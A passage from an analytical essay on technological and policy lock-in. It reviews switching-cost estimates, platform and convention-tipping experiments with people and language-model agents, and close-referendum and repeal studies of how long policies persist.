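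Government auditors measured the same cost more directly, by estimating what agencies spent on conversion. Staats (1977), in *Millions in Savings Possible in Converting Programs from One Computer to Another*, put the federal total at more than $450 million a year. Staats, who headed the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, admitted that nobody had good figures. The GAO started from the roughly $3 billion a year that the government spent on maintaining and converting programs. It assumed that agencies replaced a computer every seven years and took a year to convert, so it attributed one-seventh of that spending, about $425 million, to conversion. It added $25 million for converting programs borrowed from other installations. The method doesn't confuse switching costs with taste, but it depends heavily on rules of thumb.

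A later audit, GAO (1980), examined six purchases in which agencies had changed systems. In all six, the agency had underestimated the cost and time of converting its programs. With corrected figures, the existing supplier would have won two of the six, and better estimates could have saved about $5.1 million in total. The audit attributed much of the problem to missing records, since an installation might convert only once in eight years and the staff who had done the last conversion had often left. Forecasts of what a conversion would cost ten years later deserve even less trust, since these agencies underestimated conversions they were about to carry out.

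The auditors did find that computers were getting cheaper while the programs written for them were getting more expensive, so a growing share of what an agency owned was tied to a particular make. Accumulation of this kind can close a window, but part of it was within the agencies' control. Staats complains in his report of programmers who needlessly used features found only on their current machine, and Greenstein (1997), in *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors*, argues that buyers with foresight know that everyday decisions about programming and maintenance affect the cost of switching vendors. Two offices that bought the same computer on the same day could therefore have quite different windows for switching.

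Buyers could also influence who bore the cost of switching. In *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, Cabral and Greenstein (1989) analysed whether agencies should count conversion costs when they compared bids. Counting them protects the buyer from an expensive move, but it also lets the existing supplier charge more and still win. A buyer who ignores them may therefore get a lower price without switching suppliers.

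### From a cost to a window

Turning a switching cost into a window takes two more numbers: the gain from switching and the rate at which the cost grows. If the cost today is *C*, the gain is *B* and the cost grows by a fraction *g* each year, the window lasts

*t\** = ln(*B*/*C*) / ln(1 + *g*)

years. Take the cost of 30 for B's customers in the example above, and suppose that switching would gain them 60. The cost has to double before switching stops being worthwhile. At 15 per cent a year that takes about 5 years, and at 5 per cent about 14.

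The table shows how the window, in years, depends on the starting cost when the gain is 60.

| Cost today | Growing 5% a year | Growing 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 28 | 10 |
| 30 | 14 | 5 |
| 45 | 6 | 2 |
| 64 | closed | closed |

If an estimate of 30 is twice the true switching cost, an error within the range that Simonov and colleagues found, the window is 10 years rather than 5. If it is half the true cost, the window has already closed. The choice of method has a similar effect. Shy's formula gave A's customers a switching cost of 64 when production cost nothing and 34 when each unit cost 50 to make. With a gain of 60 and growth of 15 per cent, their window has closed if the switching cost is 64 and has about four years left if it is 34.

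The gain may grow too, as it did for the Southern railways while their trade with the North increased. If it grows by 3 per cent a year, the five-year window lengthens to a little over six years and the fourteen-year window to 36. The fourteen-year window lengthens so much because the gap between the growth rates of the switching cost and the gain shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2.

The studies do not measure how fast switching costs grow. Handel followed one firm through one change, and Shy's bank figures are for a single year. Greenstein combined purchases from 1972 to 1983 into one set of estimates. Measuring growth would take at least two comparable estimates some years apart, and even those might leave the rate very uncertain. Suppose researchers estimate a switching cost at 30 and, four years later, at 52, and each figure could be wrong by 20 per cent either way. The cost may have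 grown by as little as 4 per cent a year or as much as 27. If the gain from switching is 60, the window may already have closed, or it may have nine years left.

Most of the estimates also describe one customer leaving while everybody else stays. That matters little for margarine but a great deal for a shared standard. In *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, Farrell and Klemperer explain that a buyer's early choice gives the seller power over that same buyer later if there is a switching cost, and over other buyers if there is a network effect.

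Suppose switching to a new program alone would cost an office 30, including 20 from trouble exchanging files with offices that still use the old one. If the benefit of switching is 25, the office will keep the old program, and a researcher studying its choices will correctly find a switching cost of 30. But if every office switched at once, the trouble with files would disappear and the cost would fall to 10 each. Every office would gain if arranging the move cost less than 15 per office. The researcher's figure therefore overstates each office's switching cost in a joint move and omits the cost of arranging it.

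Arranging the switch can be the larger part of its cost. Bresnahan (1996), on the shift from mainframes to networks of smaller computers, stresses the cost of what users have to invent for themselves when their applications are complex or unusual. Commercial software cannot easily lower this cost. An organisation that depends on several others has to wait for their inventions as well as its own.

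The Southern railways put up with the 5-foot gauge for years because they had no agreement to change it together. Someone studying them one by one before 1886 would probably have inferred from the delay that changing gauge was very expensive.

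## Experiments that rerun an adoption process

The Southern railways changed gauge once, in the nineteenth century, and we can't rerun that history to see how often they would have kept the old gauge. An experimenter can start the same market many times and count how often the inferior option wins, which is why Vergne and Durand asked for more experiments.

### Sixty contests between two platforms

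In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had eighty people play in groups of four. Each group had two players of each of two types, which can stand for buyers and sellers. The game had two platforms. Each platform paid players more when players of the other type chose it too, and usually less when the other player of their own type did. A contest lasted 15 rounds. Only one platform, usually the inferior one, was available in the first five rounds, and players could choose either one in the last ten.

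In one version, players earned 9 points a round if all four chose the better platform and 7 if all four chose the inferior one. If only one player switched to the better platform, that player earned 1. A group could get stuck on the inferior platform because nobody gained by switching first.

According to a summary by HKUST (2010), Hossain's university, every market tipped to a single platform, never the inferior one. Even when the better platform arrived late and cost more to use, it had 90 per cent of the market after four rounds. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of settling on an inferior platform lay "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace". The economist Peter Klein, in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (2009), took the result as further support for his view that QWERTY effects have no economic significance.

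Sixty contests without a failure are plausibly consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5 per cent, if the contests were independent. But the same people played several contests each, and if only twenty of the sixty count as separate evidence, the limit rises to about 14 per cent. In some contests the better platform had the head start, so players had little chance of getting stuck on the worse one.

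Tom Bozzo (2009), on the blog Angry Bear, made the more basic objection that the experiment omits both halves of Arthur's model. Payoffs depended only on who chose a platform in the current round, so earlier adoptions added nothing to its value. The same four players also took part in every round, so the order of arrival could not vary. The game has more than one equilibrium, meaning a state in which no player gains by switching alone, though Bozzo thought it had only one. Everyone choosing the inferior platform is an equilibrium, but only the players' expectations of one another could keep them there.

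Hossain and Morgan regard self-fulfilling expectations as the essence of David's argument about the keyboard. But David also relied on the cost of retraining typists. The experiment had no equivalent cost, since players could change platform in any round at no extra charge.

### A prize on the inferior platform

Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with the original software and instructions and got nearly the same result. They then raised a single payoff, the one a player earned for being on the inferior platform with both players of the other type and no one else of their own. This payoff resembles the profit of a shop with no competitor nearby. In the version above, it rose from 8 points to 19.

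The better platform lost most of its users, even though the change should not affect a calculating player. Someone in that position was already making the best available choice, and the position cannot last because the absent rival gains by joining. The table gives the better platform's average share of choices in the last contest of a session, once both platforms were available.

| | Better platform had the head start | Inferior platform had the head start |
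|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 99% | 93% |
| One payoff raised | 51% | 24% |

Heggedal and Helland attribute the drop to simple learning, in which people repeat whatever has paid well, so an occasional 19 points drew players back to the inferior platform. After accounting for this learning, they estimate that an inferior platform's head start made players 9 to 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one. The evidence for this effect is stronger with the raised payoff than without it.

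Even so, these groups were not locked in. With the raised payoff, players switched platforms between rounds 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent under the original payoffs, and most groups never settled on a platform. Heggedal and Helland say that these failures are not QWERTY outcomes.

Heggedal and Helland note that groups do often miss the better outcome in another type of laboratory game, the stag hunt. Each hunter can join the others in pursuing a stag, which succeeds only if everyone takes part, or catch a hare alone. One likely reason groups miss the better outcome is that the hare is a safe choice, whereas in the platform game above the worst possible payoff is 1 point on either platform. An established technology usually resembles the hare, because it keeps working for an owner who stays with it while others experiment.

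Group size probably also matters. In the replication, roughly 65 per cent of players chose the better platform in the first round they could. At that rate, four players will all choose it at once 18 per cent of the time, and twenty players less than once in 5,000 attempts. A larger group does not have to move all at once, but its first movers will find fewer partners on the better platform.

Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality. Their groups had only four or eight players, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)*, and players converged on one platform even when the two were identical. Tipping alone is therefore weak evidence that the winner was better.

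### Songs in parallel worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, describes an online music market where 14,341 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others entered one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, and the experiment assigned participants to worlds at random. The order of arrival therefore varied between worlds, and any lasting differences between them had to come from chance and its later effects.

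Salganik and his co-authors measure how unpredictable a song's success is by averaging the gaps in its share of downloads between every pair of worlds. If a song has 10 per cent of downloads in one world, 4 in another and 1 in a third, the gaps are 6, 3 and 9 points and its unpredictability is 6 points. The market's unpredictability is the average over all songs. Some gap would appear even without any influence, because different people visit each world. The researchers therefore randomly divide the participants who chose without seeing the download counts into groups and make the same calculation for them.

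Stronger social influence made success more unequal and less predictable. The best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could have almost any level of success.

Comparing at least two runs of the same adoption process measures contingency directly. The keyboard's history provides only one run, so neither Kay nor David could settle their disagreement about whether QWERTY would win again.

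*Leading the Herd astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, tested whether a false lead would last by inverting the popularity ranking, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs recovered. An early lead therefore mattered most among songs of similar quality, where a wrong outcome also does the least harm.

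Outcomes in the music market were unpredictable, but participants were not locked in. A listener who likes an unpopular song loses nothing by downloading it, whereas the owner of an unpopular video recorder has fewer films to rent. Participants probably used the download counts as a clue to which songs were worth trying.

### Overturning a convention

Other experimenters let a group settle on a convention and then try to change it. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired players at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, which they tried to give the same name. Players earned money for matching and lost money otherwise. Every group soon agreed on a name. The experimenters then added confederates, people working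 for them who always used a different name.

The largest minority that failed made up 21 per cent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25 per cent. In groups with minorities below 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In groups with minorities of 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the other players were using it. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and only the larger minority succeeded.

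A threshold between 21 and 25 per cent is about as precise an estimate as groups this small allow, since one person in a group of 24 makes up about 4 per cent of it. Earlier theories and field studies had proposed thresholds from 10 to 40 per cent.

Centola and colleagues compared the results with a model in which people choose the name that would have earned them the most in the interactions they remember. In the model, the threshold is 24.3 per cent for large populations. This fits the results well but is not quite a forecast, because they estimated the length of memory, about 12 interactions, from the same ten groups. Over short periods in the model, a minority of anywhere between 20 and 30 per cent could also succeed. They stress that 25 per cent is not a universal figure.

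In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) tested whether a threshold model could predict norm change in laboratory societies. The model assumes that people's willingness to deviate from a norm depends on how many others already have. Preferences in these societies drifted gradually away from an established norm, and each person had to weigh the benefit of leaving it against the disadvantage of being out of step with others. The model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96 per cent of the societies.

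Such a model needs detailed information about each person's threshold, the number of others who must abandon a norm before that person will. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first abandons the norm unprompted, the second follows, and eventually all ten have changed. If the second person's threshold is two instead of one, the change stops after the first person. An error of one in a single threshold can therefore turn a forecast of complete change into a forecast of almost none. In a laboratory, experimenters set the payoffs and so know a good deal about people's thresholds. Outside it, they would have to ask people, who may not know their own thresholds.

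Andreoni and colleagues also let participants decide how costly non-conformity should be. The participants set the cost too high, and harmful norms persisted. This is the clearest case of lock-in among these experiments with people. It supports David's complaint that economists take the cost of escape as given, and a forecast of *C*(*t*) may therefore have to include how people will treat defectors.

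In a similar model in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021), the same intervention can tip a population, do very little or provoke a backlash, depending on people's preferences and the cost of the new behaviour. One intervention's success is therefore a poor guide to whether the next will work.

### Conventions among language models

Researchers can rerun a process far more often when the participants are copies of a language model. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had agents play a version of the naming game with letters of the alphabet, usually in populations of 24. Each agent's prompt listed its last few rounds and did not mention that it belonged to a population. Shared conventions formed without central direction. The researchers then added agents that always used another letter.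 The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population had settled on. In populations of Llama 3.1, the weaker convention collapsed without any of these agents.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may be repeating published research from their training data. When they showed the game's rules to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. The original team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models they tested all assumed they faced a single opponent, and that an agent following a memorised script would not abandon an established convention under pressure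 from a minority. The reply is persuasive about the thresholds, because a model reciting the literature would more likely produce a figure near 25 per cent than a range from 2 to 67.

In a follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues gave simulated populations a choice between two words. Early chance decided many of the contests in small populations, but beyond a certain size the same word won every time. For one model and pair of words, the favoured word's success rate rose from 63 per cent to 100 per cent as the population grew. The size at which chance stopped mattering ranged from two agents to about 10,000. If human markets behave similarly, a laboratory group of 24 will exaggerate how much outcomes depend on history.

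Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that the share of agents needed to change a population's convention settles at a stable value in large populations but depends on the direction of change. In one case, 3 per cent of agents could move a population from one convention to another, while the reverse took more than 63 per cent. A convention's resistance to change therefore depends on the alternative, and a window can be closed for one alternative and open for another, as when VHS held off Betamax but was later replaced by DVD.

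The best advance predictions come from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, they measured how strongly a single agent followed the majority and how far it leaned toward one of the two opinions. They used both measurements to calculate when a population would tip and whether it would stay tipped after the pressure ended. The calculated tipping points matched the observed ones well on average, though individual cases scattered. After the pressure ended, the population kept its new opinion on some questions and returned to the old one on others.

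Two numbers are enough because every agent in a population is a copy of the same model, which is not true of people. Language models are also doubtful stand-ins for human adopters. In *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI* (2025), agents deciding whether to join a network learned the predicted number of users when network effects were weak. When the effects were strong, they kept expecting too many users even after seeing the results of earlier rounds. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls such simulations an "emerging but still unreliable methodology".

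### Small stakes and short memories

In Heggedal and Helland's sessions, a player who tried the better platform alone lost 6 points for one round, worth 3.6 Norwegian kroner (roughly 60 US cents). A typist who retrained on a keyboard that no employer adopted would have lost about a hundred hours. A group can easily abandon a bad choice when its members lose little by trying the alternative, so Hossain and Morgan's result probably understates how often real adopters stay with a worse technology.

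Participants in the platform games also knew the payoffs from the start, so they lacked the usual reason to wait, which is to find out which platform is better. Waiting taught them only what the other players would do.

The short horizons affect the cost curve directly. In the model that Centola and colleagues used, people remember about 12 interactions. Once a convention has held for 12 rounds, they remember nothing else, so it is as hard to overturn as one that has held for a thousand. The cost of reversal per person therefore rises for a few rounds and then stays flat. Neither the naming game nor the platform game includes the build-up of equipment and skills that makes real technologies harder to leave.

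Hossain and Morgan always gave the first platform five rounds alone. An experimenter could repeat their game with head starts of different lengths and add a charge for moving that grows with time spent on a platform. The results would show the payment needed to shift a group after each delay, which would trace *C*(*t*) for at least one market under controlled conditions.

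## Natural experiments on how long choices last

Experimenters can give one platform a longer head start than another, but they can't do the same with a country's laws or its main airport. Sometimes, though, a close vote or a war changes one place and not a similar one, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the choice. Economists call this a natural experiment. Such events affect real laws, jobs and buildings, and researchers can follow the results for decades.

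Researchers use these natural experiments to try to measure *counterfactual persistence*, meaning how much more likely an outcome is at a later date because of an earlier choice. This is different from survival. A law that passed in 1920 and is still in force has survived for a century, but if it would otherwise have passed in 1922, the 1920 vote made a difference for only two years.

### Votes that could have gone either way

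States that pass a law usually differ from states that reject it, so comparing the two groups shows little about the effect of passing it. Regression discontinuity avoids this problem by using close votes. If a measure needs 50 per cent to pass, a state where it wins 70 per cent probably has very different voters from a state where it wins 30. States where it wins 50.4 and 49.6 per cent are much alike, and bad weather on polling day could have swapped their results. Researchers plot a later outcome against the vote share and measure how far the outcome jumps at 50 per cent. The measure's popularity can't explain the jump, because it is almost the same just above and just below 50 per cent.

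*Long-Term Consequences of Election Results* (2015) applies the method to American legislators. In the House of Representatives, a Republican who barely won was 39 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively than a Democrat who barely won a similar district. The party that won a near-tie was more likely than not to hold the seat ten years later. In the Senate and state lower houses, this was still true after thirty years. The effect was smaller in states with term limits and larger where no incumbent was running, since the winners of open seats tend to be younger. Most of the persistence therefore seems to come from individual politicians who keep winning re-election, and it should end when they leave.

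The method fails if candidates or campaigners can turn a narrow loss into a narrow win, and critics have raised this possibility for House elections. The study's results were similar without the very closest races, which such manoeuvres would affect most.

### Eight hundred close referendums

Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford University, measured how long policies last by studying more than 800 that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. He used only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, and traced whether each policy, or some version of it, was in force in later years. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* reprints the abstract of his paper.

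After 100 years, just under 80 per cent of the narrowly passed policies were in force, against just under 40 per cent of the narrowly failed ones. Passing a policy therefore made it about 40 percentage points more likely to be law a century later. According to Stanford IRISS, a social science institute that gave the researcher a fellowship, the result held across a wide range of topics and political contexts. Smaller datasets covering shorter periods, on Congress and on referendums abroad, showed a similar pattern.

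The day after a vote, every winning measure is law and no losing one is, a gap of 100 percentage points. Over the century, the gap shrank by about 60 points. Defeated measures that later became law account for 40 of these, and winning measures that ceased to be law account for the other 20. Most of the narrowing happened in the first few years and decades, and then the gap levelled off.

That early period is the closest available measurement of a reversibility window. Supporters of a defeated policy often reversed the defeat while it was recent, but rarely did so after a few decades. The measurement is imprecise because "the first few years and decades" could mean five years or thirty, and the figure is an average over 800 policies that may each have had a different window.

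### Why a constant hazard rate fits badly

The *hazard rate* is the chance that something still in place ends in the next period. If 1,000 laws are in force on 1 January and legislatures repeal ten of them during the year, the hazard rate is 1 per cent a year. For the gap between passed and failed policies, the hazard rate is the share of the remaining gap that disappears each year.

The simplest forecast assumes a constant hazard rate. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life at about 50 years, so the gap fell from 100 points to about 50 in the first half-century, a hazard rate of 1.4 per cent a year. At that rate, the gap would have fallen to 25 points by year 100. It was about 40, so the hazard rate in the second half-century was only about 0.45 per cent a year.

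The difference matters a great deal for how long a vote makes a difference. Freitas-Groff thinks that passing a policy keeps it in force for at least 100 more years on average, and that his results, taken at face value, suggest about 150. The two hazard rates give almost exactly that figure:

| Period | Extra years in force |
|---|---|
| First 100 years | 58 |
| Afterwards, if the gap keeps shrinking by 0.45% a year | 90 |
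| Afterwards, if it shrinks by 1.4% a year | 29 |

The total is 148 years with the lower rate and 87 with the higher one. About 60 per cent of the larger figure comes from years nobody has observed yet. Even the estimate at 100 years uses only referendums from the first quarter of the twentieth century, because later ones are less than 100 years old.

Either total is much longer than campaigners have assumed. Organisations that estimate the value of lobbying for a law often suppose that a victory brings the law forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff thinks the real figure is more than ten times that, but he would use 50 to 100 years because a law can lose its importance while still in force, for example if it outlasts the technology it covers.

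### Attention that fades

He attributes persistence to declining interest. A question tends to reach the ballot when people care about it unusually strongly. Interest then returns to its normal level, whichever side won, and few people have a reason to raise the question again.

Coate and Morris proposed a different explanation in *Policy Persistence* (1995). They argued that a policy encourages its beneficiaries to act in ways that make them value it more in future. A farmer who receives a subsidy for growing sugar may buy machinery that is useless for anything else, and will then fight harder to keep the subsidy. Most closing-window arguments assume this kind of self-reinforcement, but Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies build their own support or that voters change their minds after a referendum.

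If he is right, a policy can stay in place for a century even though another campaign to change it would cost no more in year 60 than in year 2. The window closes because people lose interest in the issue, and it can reopen when something revives their interest. Consistent with this, policies that were likely to attract more attention after the vote persisted less. AI will probably stay in the news, so laws about it may be easier to reverse than the average for state referendums suggests.

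Freitas-Groff tested whether the persistent policies were too trivial for anyone to revisit, using a five-point rating of each policy's impact and official forecasts of how it would change the state's budget. Neither measure predicted how long the effect lasted. Excluding obsolete policies made the effect larger, because legislatures often repeal them.

### Limits of the close-vote evidence

Comparing close votes measures the effect of winning when opinion is evenly split. Policies with broad support might pass eventually anyway, so winning a particular vote might matter less for them. In states that require a supermajority, Freitas-Groff found broadly similar persistence for measures with support well above 50 per cent. In a simulation, the effect after 100 years was about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55 per cent support.

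That reassurance may not extend beyond his data to other subjects. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) examines local votes on school spending, where narrow approval raised house prices. According to the paper, the effect could differ in size or even have the opposite sign in districts with decisive votes, because those districts attract different kinds of people than evenly divided ones do.

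Another difficulty is that a different policy may later substitute for one that failed. If voters reject a welfare rule for farm animals and the legislature later shrinks the whole industry, the animals may end up about as well off, but the data show only a failed policy. Freitas-Groff thinks this effect is small, because substitution should matter much more for some topics than for others, and he finds little difference between them. He is less sure about proposals that can be watered down. Failed bills in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and taxes showed a similar pattern. In these cases, an early victory may affect the strength of the eventual law more than whether one passes.

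Repeated votes also complicate the comparison. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) describes the problem for school districts that vote on whether to borrow for new buildings. A district that narrowly votes no this year may vote yes next year, so a later comparison mixes the effects of both votes. The usual remedy, which Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein devised in 2010, is to estimate how often districts that first vote no go on to vote yes, and adjust for it.

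When Freitas-Groff applied their method, the estimated effect of a successful campaign rose from about 40 percentage points to about 60. To see how the two estimates can differ, suppose that winning makes a policy 60 points more likely to be in force, and that a third of defeated campaigns win on a later attempt. The losers then recover 20 of those points, which leaves a gap of 40 between winners and losers. The 40-point estimate is right for a movement that will keep trying, while the 60-point estimate is right for a campaign with only one chance, which is usually what people have in mind when they warn of a closing window.

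### Towns that voted on open land

The evidence is more precise for shorter periods. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) studied American towns that asked voters for money to preserve open land. Between 1988 and 2012, 1,031 municipalities held 1,640 such referendums.

Towns that narrowly rejected an open-land referendum held 0.47 more referendums over the next five years than towns that narrowly approved one, and they passed 0.28 more. More than half of the additional votes came within a single year. Second attempts succeeded about half the time. A conventional comparison of all the towns that approved a referendum with all those that rejected one gave an estimate that differed by a factor of about ten, presumably because towns that vote heavily for open land tend to keep voting for it.

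On these figures, roughly one narrow defeat in four was reversed within five years. In Freitas-Groff's data, just under 40 per cent of narrow defeats had become law after a century. Town spending votes differ from state policies, and a town can organise a new vote much more easily than a state can. But if the two are at all alike, most reversals happen quickly.

However, Gill and colleagues found that towns where the first referendum failed never fully caught up in conservation funding with towns where it passed, partly because most did not win a later vote and partly because the later proposals asked for less money. Counting laws would not show this funding gap. Delay can also cause permanent losses, because a developer may build on a farm before the town votes again.

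### When Congress repeals a law

Studies of repeal track how long enacted laws last, but they do not show what would have happened if those laws had never passed. Still, they cover national statutes, which are more relevant to most closing-window arguments than town bonds are.

Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead studied repeals by Congress since the end of Reconstruction. Ragusa reports in *Undoing Past Policies* that a law is most likely to be repealed within ten years of passage, after which the probability drops sharply. He gives several reasons why repeal is hard however old the law is. Legislators writing a new law can adjust its terms and trade votes until they have a majority, but a repeal offers only a choice between the law as it stands and the situation before it. The people who benefit from a law also tend to be few and well organised, while those who would gain from its repeal are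 many and barely notice what it costs them. The party that passed the law will also defend it as part of its reputation.

The ten-year figure doesn't prove that a window closed, because the hazard rate can fall without any law becoming harder to repeal. Suppose that 30 of every 100 laws are fragile, with a 10 per cent chance of repeal each year, and that the other 70 have a 0.1 per cent chance. In the first year, the hazard rate for the whole group is about 3 per cent. Twenty years later it is about 0.6 per cent because most of the fragile laws have been repealed, even though each surviving law is as easy to repeal as it was on the day it passed.

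Laws raise the same problem as margarine shoppers. An opponent of a particular law may be wrong to treat the falling rate as a deadline, since the rate could fall in the same way without one. The same objection applies to the declining hazard rate in Freitas-Groff's data. Close votes make the policies that pass comparable at the start to those that fail, but they don't show whether the rate later falls because each policy becomes more secure or because the vulnerable ones drop out.

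Politics also matters more than a law's age. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* (2015) describes major repeals from 1877 to 2012, which came in spikes. Repeals were more common when the majority party was ideologically united and when it had just returned to power after a long time in the minority. The Republicans who took Congress in 1995 met both conditions, and over the next few years they repealed the national speed limit and the Glass-Steagall banking law. Glass-Steagall was more than sixty years old by then, so lasting past a ten-year window had not protected it from repeal.

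How long a law lasts also depends on how it passed. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that laws from strong, unified coalitions lasted longer without amendment than laws from diverse ones. Many people would guess the opposite, because they expect a broad compromise to have more supporters. A forecaster would therefore need to know who passed a law and who will win the next several elections, and nobody can reliably predict those elections.

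Ragusa notes that Congress can also effectively undo a law without repealing it, by amending it or withholding funds. The hazard rate of repeal is therefore a lower limit on how often people reverse what a law does. For example, he expected the clean-energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 to have a good chance of surviving, because Republican districts received much of the money. In July 2025 Congress cut many of them short in a budget law but left the rest of the act in place, so a study that counts repeals would record the act as surviving.

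### Airports, river towns and bombed cities

Airports and cities take decades to build, so one might expect the cost of reversing a decision about them to grow much more predictably than the cost of reversing a law, which a legislature can change quickly.

*History and Industry Location* (Redding, Sturm and Wolf, 2011) studies Germany's main air hub, which was in Berlin before the Second World War. The hub moved to Frankfurt after the division of the country cut West Berlin off from the rest of West Germany. Reunification in 1990 removed the reason for the move, but the hub did not return. Because the division had nothing to do with the merits of either airport, this is unusually good evidence that an outside event can shift an industry from one lasting location to another.

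They also concluded that economic conditions, such as nearness to passengers, differed too little between the two cities to explain the change. One site's advantage over the other was small compared with the cost of building a new hub, so in the closing-window argument's terms, *C* exceeded *B* by 1990.

It's much harder to say when the window closed. For political reasons, the hub could not return to Berlin until 1990, so nobody can observe whether it would have gone back in 1955 or 1970. The window may have closed within a few years of the move or shortly before reunification. Because the two sites were about equally good, the loss from staying in Frankfurt was probably small.

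In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) studied towns such as Richmond, Virginia, that grew up where boats travelling inland from the American coast met the first falls or rapids. Goods had to be carried around the falls, which is called portage, and the falls later powered mills. Canals, railways and other sources of power made both advantages obsolete long ago, yet the old portage sites are still more densely populated than otherwise similar places along the same rivers, and their lead has not faded.

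Old buildings alone don't easily explain that pattern, because if nothing else held people there, the population should have spread out as the buildings wore out. Bleakley and Lin think a better explanation is that people and firms gain from being near each other, which is the increasing return in Arthur's model. Their study shows that early locations can last for well over a century after the original reason for them has gone, but not that anyone would be better off if Richmond were somewhere else.

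Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) found that most Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War returned to their former relative size within about 15 years. Hiroshima had returned to its pre-war trend by about 1975. American bombing destroyed almost half of all the buildings in 66 cities, and some cities suffered far more than others. If history determined which cities were large, a shock of this size should have permanently changed their ranking. A later paper by Davis and Weinstein, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2008), found that cities typically also recovered the particular industries they had before the war.

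Bombed cities may have recovered because of their geography or because of history that survived the bombing. People still owned their plots, knew where their families and customers had lived, and could expect everyone else to return to the same place. Recovery alone doesn't show whether a good harbour or this shared expectation brought people back, so it isn't enough to conclude that geography fixes where cities go and that early choices matter less than the path-dependence literature supposes.

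Duration probably matters as well. The bombing lasted for months, which gave rival cities little time to build up an advantage, whereas Frankfurt had more than forty years. In Arthur's model, a shock has a permanent effect only if it carries the market past a barrier, and even an enormous shock may not do that if it is brief. Three cases are too few to establish how long a shock has to last.

### How much of the persistence is noise

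The portage study is one of many that link the present condition of places to events in their distant past. Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many of these studies greatly overstate how certain their results are.

His objection is that places near each other tend to be alike in income, religion, climate and almost everything else, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. A hundred towns may therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred independent observations. If the towns lie in ten regions and those within each region are practically identical, the study effectively has ten observations, and its margin of error should be about three times as wide as the usual formula gives. A result that seemed overwhelming, at five standard errors from zero, would then be only 1.6 standard errors from zero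 and could easily be due to chance.

Kelly tested 27 persistence studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical variable in each with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map, as real conditions do. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the historical variable did. When he replaced the modern outcome with noise, the historical variable was often still a highly significant predictor of it.

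Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence*, a blog post about a survey of this literature, accepts that spatial autocorrelation could bias the estimates but points out that many papers correct for it. The correction usually treats places within a chosen distance of one another as related, so a researcher who chooses too short a distance will still be overconfident. A finding that fails Kelly's test may still be true, because failing shows only that the data cannot distinguish the claimed effect from noise.

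Broadstreet mentions a second difficulty that adjusting the margins cannot fix. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a medieval trading post made a town rich today. If they ignore the town's later schools and railways, they may credit the trading post with wealth that those produced. If they adjust for them, they may remove part of the trading post's effect, since the post may be why the town got a railway. Longer periods contain more of these intermediate events.

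Kelly's criticism hardly applies to the air hub, where the weakness is that Germany is a single case. It is a fair concern about the portage towns, although comparing places along the same river removes some of the regional differences that worry him. The referendum studies are the least vulnerable to it, because near-ties occur in different states and decades and chance decides which side wins. Their remaining weakness is that similar proposals often reach the ballot in several states at about the same time, so 800 close votes may provide rather fewer than 800 independent observations.

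## The track record of past closing-window claims

Studies of referendums and air hubs show how long choices last, but not whether people can tell in advance when a choice is about to become permanent. A claim that a window will close by a certain date is a forecast, which anyone can check against events once the date has passed.

No systematic count of closing-window claims appears to exist. Researchers have tallied expired predictions of climate catastrophe, but predicting a disaster is different from predicting when it will be too late to prevent one. The eight claims scored here are famous cases from markets, arms control and climate policy.

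### The scoring rule

A claim counts only if the people making it named a date or an event after which action would be too late or much harder. "Soon" is not enough. Each claim that qualifies gets one of four marks:

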